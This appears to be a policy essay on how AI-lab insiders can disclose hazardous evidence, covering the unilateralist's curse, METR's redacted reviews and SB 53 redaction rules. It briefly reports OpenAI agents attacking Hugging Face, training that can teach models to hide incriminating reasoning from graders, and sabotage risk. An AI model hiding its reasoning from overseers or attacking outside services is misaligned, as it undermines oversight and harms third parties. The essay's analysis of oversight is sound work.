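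Koch and his co-authors make a good case that companies can't be left to decide alone what evaluators see. But their argument doesn't justify letting employees send anything to any group that calls itself a safety organisation, and LawAI's concern about weights and dangerous capabilities is a serious reason for limits. That concern is much weaker for a redacted document sent to an evaluator the company already works with. A law could protect reports to evaluators that have shown a government agency they can store and judge sensitive material, without protecting disclosure to everyone else.

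There may soon be more candidates for such a list. According to Hashim and colleagues, the White House's AI task force has given developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. But auditors have an obvious reason not to annoy the companies that pay them. Evaluators can also be vulnerable. Sayidali and colleagues note that the federal whistleblower proposals leave out unpaid academics and testers, whose access a company can cut off when they find something inconvenient.

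### Journalists and the public

US whistleblower laws for private employees rarely protect disclosures to the press, and neither SB 53 nor Grassley's bill does. European law is more generous. The EU's whistleblower directive of 2019, which member states put into effect through their own laws, protects people who make information public in any of these situations:

- They have already reported it to the authorities, who did not take appropriate action.
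- They reasonably believe there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, such as a risk of irreversible damage.
- They reasonably believe that reporting to the authorities would expose them to retaliation or would probably achieve nothing, for instance because someone might destroy the evidence.

According to Longterm Wiki's *AI Whistleblower Protections*, Article 87 of the EU's AI Act applies the directive to breaches of that act, with protections starting in August 2026. The directive covers contractors, shareholders and board members as well as employees, so it protects many insiders whom SB 53 leaves out. The information must concern a breach of the law, so the directive doesn't cover every danger.

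Under the directive's version of the necessity rule, people escape liability for breaking a confidentiality agreement only if they have reasonable grounds to believe that the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach. If Larkfield were a European company and its release broke the AI Act, an employee could probably meet this test for the e-mail and the overall score. It would be much harder to argue that the public needed three pages of instructions for making a weapon. The risk of irreversible damage may justify going public, but publishing the instructions could itself cause such damage.

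A newspaper can keep a document private while it consults experts, as The New York Times did with the chatbot transcripts. Large newsrooms have some experience storing secrets, but they make mistakes, as the failed redactions of Snowden's files show. Few have scientists on staff. An insider who publishes evidence can't control who reads it, so it has to be safe for everyone.

### Consulting an expert without sharing the evidence

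An insider may be unsure whether they have anything to report. Showing the evidence to a friend at another laboratory could break a confidentiality agreement and spread hazardous details, even if the friend concludes the worry was mistaken.

The AI Whistleblower Initiative offers a service called Third Opinion for this situation. The insider asks a question in general terms, without confidential information, and the initiative helps find independent experts to answer it. Larkfield's employee could ask, for example, whether a model that outscores trained biologists on laboratory troubleshooting would give a beginner serious help. The employee wouldn't need to name Larkfield, give the score or quote the model.

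Such a question can still reveal sensitive information. If only one company has a model that good, experts may guess the company, and a question about an unusual training method could reveal the method. A vaguer question is safer, but the answer will be less specific. An expert can say what kind of result would be alarming but can't tell, without seeing the transcript, whether the model's instructions would work.

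## Who should decide what is too dangerous to publish?

Before OpenAI dismissed Mikita Balesni, he and the company had each judged for themselves what outsiders could safely see. An insider who decides alone may underestimate a hazard, and a company may exaggerate one to protect itself.

### The unilateralist's curse

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a hypothetical case in which a group of scientists accidentally creates an airborne form of HIV. Most of them think publishing the discovery is too risky, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference, and the details soon become widely known. This illustrates the unilateralist's curse, the tendency for a harmful act to happen when any one of several well-meaning people can perform it alone.

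Suppose several employees of Larkfield, the company in the invented case file, have the same dangerous transcript, and publishing it would do one unit more harm than good. Each employee estimates the value of publishing. Each estimate is off by a random amount, which follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of one unit. An employee wrongly concludes that publishing would do good if their error is more than one unit in its favour, which happens about 16 per cent of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of *N* employees makes this mistake is

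P = 1 − 0.841ᴺ

This comes to about 16 per cent with one employee, 58 per cent with five and 82 per cent with ten.

The average of the ten estimates would probably be close to the truth, but the most optimistic employee decides what happens, even though nobody in this example is selfish or biased towards publishing. Every newsroom that receives a copy increases the number of people who can publish it.

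Bostrom and colleagues give the hydrogen bomb article in The Progressive as a possible real example, though they think it may be too soon to say whether publishing it was a mistake. They are surer about Thomas Austin, a landowner who released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done the same but hadn't. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

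The calculation treats publication as a yes-or-no choice, but an insider can also choose what to include. Larkfield's employee could publish the e-mail that ordered the release and withhold the transcript. Publishing the e-mail by mistake would probably do little harm, so the curse is a weak reason to withhold it. The curse is a much stronger reason to withhold the transcript, because nobody could undo the mistake of publishing it.

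### Taking other people's judgment into account

The first remedy Bostrom and colleagues consider is for the people involved to share their evidence and reasoning. Larkfield's employees could discuss the transcript with colleagues who have already read it, which wouldn't spread it further. But they may not know who else has read it, and a colleague might report them for asking.

Another remedy is to demand a bigger expected benefit before publishing. Bidders at an auction face a similar problem, because the person who values an item most wins it and has often overestimated its worth. Sensible bidders therefore offer less than they think the item is worth. An insider can make a similar adjustment by asking how good publication would look if everyone else with the evidence thought it was a bad idea.

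Bostrom and colleagues calculate how much more cautious each person should be if the true values of such acts average zero and vary as widely as people's errors in estimating them. Two people should each act only if they estimate a benefit of at least 0.54 units, and four people only if they estimate at least one unit. With four people, this rule cuts the chance that someone publishes the harmful transcript from about 50 per cent to 9 per cent. There is still a 94 per cent chance that someone would publish something truly worth one unit.

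That is a large benefit with a small drawback, but it requires everyone to follow the rule and know roughly how many others there are. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can usually make such calculations. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that people often wrongly think the curse affects everyone regardless of how they reason.

The third remedy is for people to let someone else decide, even if they still disagree. They could follow existing laws and customs, hold a vote, or act only if they believe a majority would approve. In 1974, for example, American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. The pause held until the following year, when a conference at Asilomar, California, produced guidelines.

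The table applies the same assumptions to five people under different rules. The harmful disclosure does one unit of net harm, and the beneficial one does one unit of net good.

| Rule | Chance that the harmful disclosure comes out | Chance that the beneficial disclosure comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Any one person can publish | 58% | Over 99% |
| One chosen person decides | 16% | 84% |
| A majority must agree | 3% | 97% |
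| All five must agree | Under 1% | 42% |

A majority vote does well at both preventing harmful disclosures and allowing beneficial ones. Requiring unanimity almost eliminates harmful disclosures, but it also blocks most beneficial ones, because any one person can veto them. Bostrom and colleagues treat such vetoes as another form of the unilateralist's curse.

It is less clear who should vote. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that most of Daniel Ellsberg's colleagues with access to the Pentagon study would presumably have voted against leaking it, but suggest that counting outsiders might have changed the result. But outsiders can't read a secret document before voting on it, so they would have to rely on someone's description. In a vote among Larkfield's employees, some voters may have a conflict of interest because they own shares in the company or helped make the decision that the evidence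 exposes.

### When everyone stays silent

The calculation also depends on the errors being independent. If Larkfield's employees all relied on the same assessors' report, and it misled them all in the same way, the chance of a harmful disclosure would be 16 per cent regardless of the number of employees, and a majority vote would not reduce it. Shared errors therefore weaken the curse, but they also make agreement less reassuring. A reader's comment on *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* gives the example of a population in which 90 per cent of people take their opinion on a topic from the same guru. Their agreement is hardly better evidence than the guru's opinion alone.

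The essay argues that people are already under too much pressure to conform, including from loyalty to friends and the threat of lawsuits and lost promotions. It says people who oppose an action should point to specific harms instead of citing a general rule against acting alone. It accepts that sharing weapons technology calls for particular caution, but says well-meaning individuals are at most a minor part of that danger. This seems to underestimate the risk from AI insiders, who may have a dangerous transcript because their job is to prevent harm.

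Fear of dismissal can make disclosure much less likely. Suppose five insiders know something, but nine in ten of those who favour disclosing it stay silent out of fear. If disclosure would do one unit of good, the chance that anyone discloses falls from over 99 per cent to 36 per cent. If it would do one unit of harm, the chance falls from 58 per cent to 8 per cent. In such a company, the public is more likely to miss a useful warning than to receive a harmful one.

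Fear also makes colleagues' silence harder to interpret. If ten people have read a transcript and none has published it, they may all think it too dangerous, or they may be worried about their jobs or waiting for someone else to act. Their silence is good evidence of a hazard only if they felt free to speak.

Bostrom and colleagues accept that the unilateralist's curse could do good by offsetting pressures to conform. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), an earlier draft of their paper, adds that deferring to the group can help the wrong groups. Its example is a cartel of mafia bosses, any of whom can destroy it by leaving. Society may be better off if each boss leaves as soon as it seems best, without considering what the others think. Executives hiding a broken safety promise are a milder case, and the public gains if one of them refuses to go along.

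An insider could reasonably respond to both dangers by reporting wrongdoing quickly but being slow to publish hazardous details. The insider needs someone else's judgment much more when deciding whether to publish those details than when deciding whether to report wrongdoing.

### The company's conflict of interest

The company could make this decision. It has scientists who understand the evidence, it knows which weaknesses it hasn't fixed, and the unilateralist's curse can't arise with a single decision-maker. But Bostrom and colleagues warn that giving the decision to one person or institution doesn't protect against that decision-maker's biases.

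Suppose a company counts embarrassment and lost sales as public harms, which lowers its estimate of a disclosure's value by two units. It would then block a disclosure truly worth one unit 84 per cent of the time. It could do this without lying, because people who have spent years building a product may believe that bad publicity would help reckless competitors.

Companies can withhold information without claiming it is hazardous. OpenAI discovered it had accidentally let some programs that grade its models during training see the models' written reasoning. This can teach a model to leave incriminating thoughts out of that reasoning. OpenAI investigated and concluded that the effect was probably small. It showed a draft of its findings to Redwood Research, which mostly agreed.

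Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* notes that OpenAI left out how much reinforcement learning it had used, because that was commercially sensitive. Redwood considered this the most important missing fact, because even slight pressure on a model's reasoning could have a serious effect if the training went on long enough.

Redwood describes three ways to treat evidence that a company doesn't share. OpenAI's argument looked very reasonable if readers assumed that the missing facts supported it, somewhat weaker if they ignored claims that OpenAI hadn't backed up, and not at all convincing if they assumed OpenAI had chosen its evidence to persuade them. OpenAI added answers to Redwood's most important questions before publishing, so the review made its account more informative even though OpenAI still withheld its central commercial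 secret.

A company that labelled such a fact a danger to the public would be harder to challenge, because critics would seem to be asking for something reckless. Outsiders could rarely catch it doing this, so the lack of a proven case is little reassurance. The US government greatly overstated the danger when it described much of the Pentagon study as a threat to national security.

Few companies have given anyone independent a clear role in such decisions. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' written safety policies against 65 criteria drawn partly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 per cent. Seven of the twelve policies scored nothing for involving internal auditors, and it was often unclear who had the final say or could veto a decision. The scores measure written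 commitments, so some companies may do better in practice.

### What OpenAI could cut from METR's report

An outside investigator can see more than the public and has less reason than the company to hide bad news. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, two people from METR and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices studying how the agents had behaved. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 in computing credits for the work.

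METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of the investigation. OpenAI gave the investigators more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and chose the dates the investigation would cover. The two sides agreed on seven questions and left others out of scope, including whether the incident was part of a broader pattern. The investigators could not run the research model responsible for most of the activity. OpenAI said it had also closed the model to its own researchers.

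METR could always describe the general scope and terms of the investigation, but OpenAI could redact anything else that was not already public. The two sides tried to agree on wording that would tell readers what was missing. If they could not agree on how to describe an important redaction, METR could signal this in a statement at the top of the report. The published statement says that, apart from what the report explicitly notes, OpenAI "redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions".

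METR's private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30, citing intellectual property, so METR paraphrased others. It put the paraphrases in curly brackets and used angle brackets inside them where it was unsure what the original meant. This practice lets readers see which words are the model's own, and an insider could easily copy it.

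METR usually gave intellectual property as the reason for the other redactions too. OpenAI removed some context about how it had trained and used the research model, and details of how often the agents' working environments reset. METR wrote that it did not think the details about resets were material. It also warned that it might have rounded the figures in one graph and was deliberately not saying how, so readers cannot tell how imprecise the graph may be.

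The statement at the top is a clever safeguard because a company that removes something important and refuses to let the investigators describe it risks a public warning that something is missing. But METR decides what is important, and only in relation to its own conclusions. A redacted detail about the research model's training might not affect an account of what the agents did, but it could matter a great deal to someone asking why they did it.

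In a footnote, METR admitted that it needs good relationships with AI companies and did not want to discourage them from inviting investigators in future. It wrote that "these considerations impacted judgment calls we made" during drafting, editing and redaction, but it stood by its main claims. METR also changed some of the draft's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. METR deserves credit for the admission, but readers can't tell which passages would otherwise have been harsher.

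Critics objected that the report was not independent if the company could redact it. OpenAI could refuse to invite METR back, and had gained good publicity from an investigation whose limits it had largely set. One critic wanted investigators to have the kind of access and editorial independence that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash.

METR answered some of this in advance by describing how forthcoming OpenAI had been. The team was originally going to spend two days at OpenAI's offices, but OpenAI invited them back twice and supplied more data when they found gaps. METR thought this set an excellent precedent. Without the investigation, the public would have had only OpenAI's own account of the agents' reasoning.

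The published report contains much that embarrasses OpenAI, which suggests that the company did not use its power to remove bad news wholesale. That makes the findings METR did publish fairly credible. Drawing conclusions from what the report leaves out is riskier, especially on questions METR was not allowed to investigate.

Other arrangements have given companies even more freedom. In METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, participating companies could withdraw silently at any time before approving the use of their non-public information. They could also redact or anonymise that information. METR noted this only when it judged the redactions highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, so some interesting supporting details were omitted without a note. METR said the project was not designed to provide robust accountability. Companies with the worst results would have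 the most reason to withdraw silently.

### Reviewing a company's redactions

Anthropic wrote its own reports on the risk that its models might sabotage people's work, and METR reviewed both the arguments and the redactions. The first report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), describes itself as practice for obligations the company might later have under its safety policy. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared both redacted and unredacted drafts, so METR could compare what the public would see with the original.

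In its pilot sabotage risk report, Anthropic made clear which of its conclusions relied on redacted evidence, and METR interviewed an Anthropic employee to check many of the report's claims. The essay *Summary and Comments on Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk* praises this approach as a way to publish a risk report without leaking sensitive information. METR used the same approach in early 2026 for Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* found that the report generally represented its evidence clearly, though more analysis would have improved some parts. METR's later *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers a different Anthropic report, drew on five passages that the public could not read and tried to mark where its conclusions depended on non-public evidence.

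METR's arrangement with Anthropic is a better model for judging hazard than its arrangement with OpenAI. With OpenAI, METR had to negotiate over its own findings, whereas with Anthropic it could tell the public whether the company's redactions were reasonable. However, Anthropic still chose to invite METR, and a reviewer who disagrees with a redaction can only say so. The reviewer also sees only what the company hands over, so it would miss an incident that the company never wrote down.

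According to the text published by AGORA, California's SB 53 lets a developer redact the safety documents it has to publish if this is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The developer must describe "the character and justification of the redaction" as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

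Such a description would help readers tell a hazard from a commercial secret. For example, Larkfield might have to label three pages removed from its published assessment "model output giving instructions for a weapon, withheld for public safety", and it might label a removed training method "trade secret". A reader could accept the first redaction and still question the second. A company that invented a public-safety reason might also break the law's ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, although the law exempts reasonable statements made in good faith.

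But the redaction rule doesn't require anyone outside the company to check the justification before publication. The five-year rule helps mainly if something later prompts an investigation. The redaction rule also covers only documents that developers publish to comply with that part of the law, so it wouldn't apply to a transcript an employee holds.

An independent panel could fill some of this gap by reading the full text and ruling on each disputed passage. It should decide by majority, since giving each member a veto would block many harmless disclosures. A unanimity rule on the US biosecurity board, for example, would have let a single dissenter block the approval of Ron Fouchier's influenza paper. The panel would also need members with different training and employers, because specialists who share assumptions may all make the same mistake.

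### Releasing evidence when several people come forward

Independent review does little good if the company never submits the evidence and every insider is afraid to submit it. An information escrow might help. Each insider gives a sealed report to a trusted third party, which opens the reports only when a set number of people have filed one about the same matter. Legal scholars have proposed this for harassment complaints, where victims often fear being the only one to come forward.

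An escrow reduces the unilateralist's curse because one mistaken person can't trigger a release. With five insiders, the chance that the harmful transcript in the earlier example is released falls from 58 per cent to 18 per cent if two of them must lodge it, and to 3 per cent if three must.

The escrow could also make good disclosures rarer. If nine in ten insiders who favour disclosure stay silent, the chance that at least two of the five report something worth one unit is only 6 per cent, compared with 36 per cent if one report is enough. If the escrow made insiders feel safe enough that half of those in favour reported, the chance would rise to 70 per cent. So the escrow helps only if it makes insiders much more willing to report.

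The sealed reports shouldn't contain the transcript itself, since anyone who broke into the escrow would get every dangerous document at once. An insider could instead submit a short description and a hash of the transcript. The descriptions would need a standard form, perhaps giving the company, the model and the type of danger, so that the escrow could match them.

A company could try to abuse this system. If two reports are enough, a manager who suspects a leak could lodge a false one to find out whether anyone else has lodged one. The escrow could make this harder by checking each report and never telling the people who lodged them each other's names. Requiring more reports would also help, but would leave more warnings sealed. A sole witness would never reach the threshold and would need another route. US whistleblower laws probably would not protect an insider who lodged a report with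 a private escrow.

Several insiders may also misjudge how much a transcript would help an attacker, even if they are right that the public needs a warning. The escrow should therefore release their reports to a regulator or an independent panel, which could get the transcript from the insiders or the company and decide which passages to publish.
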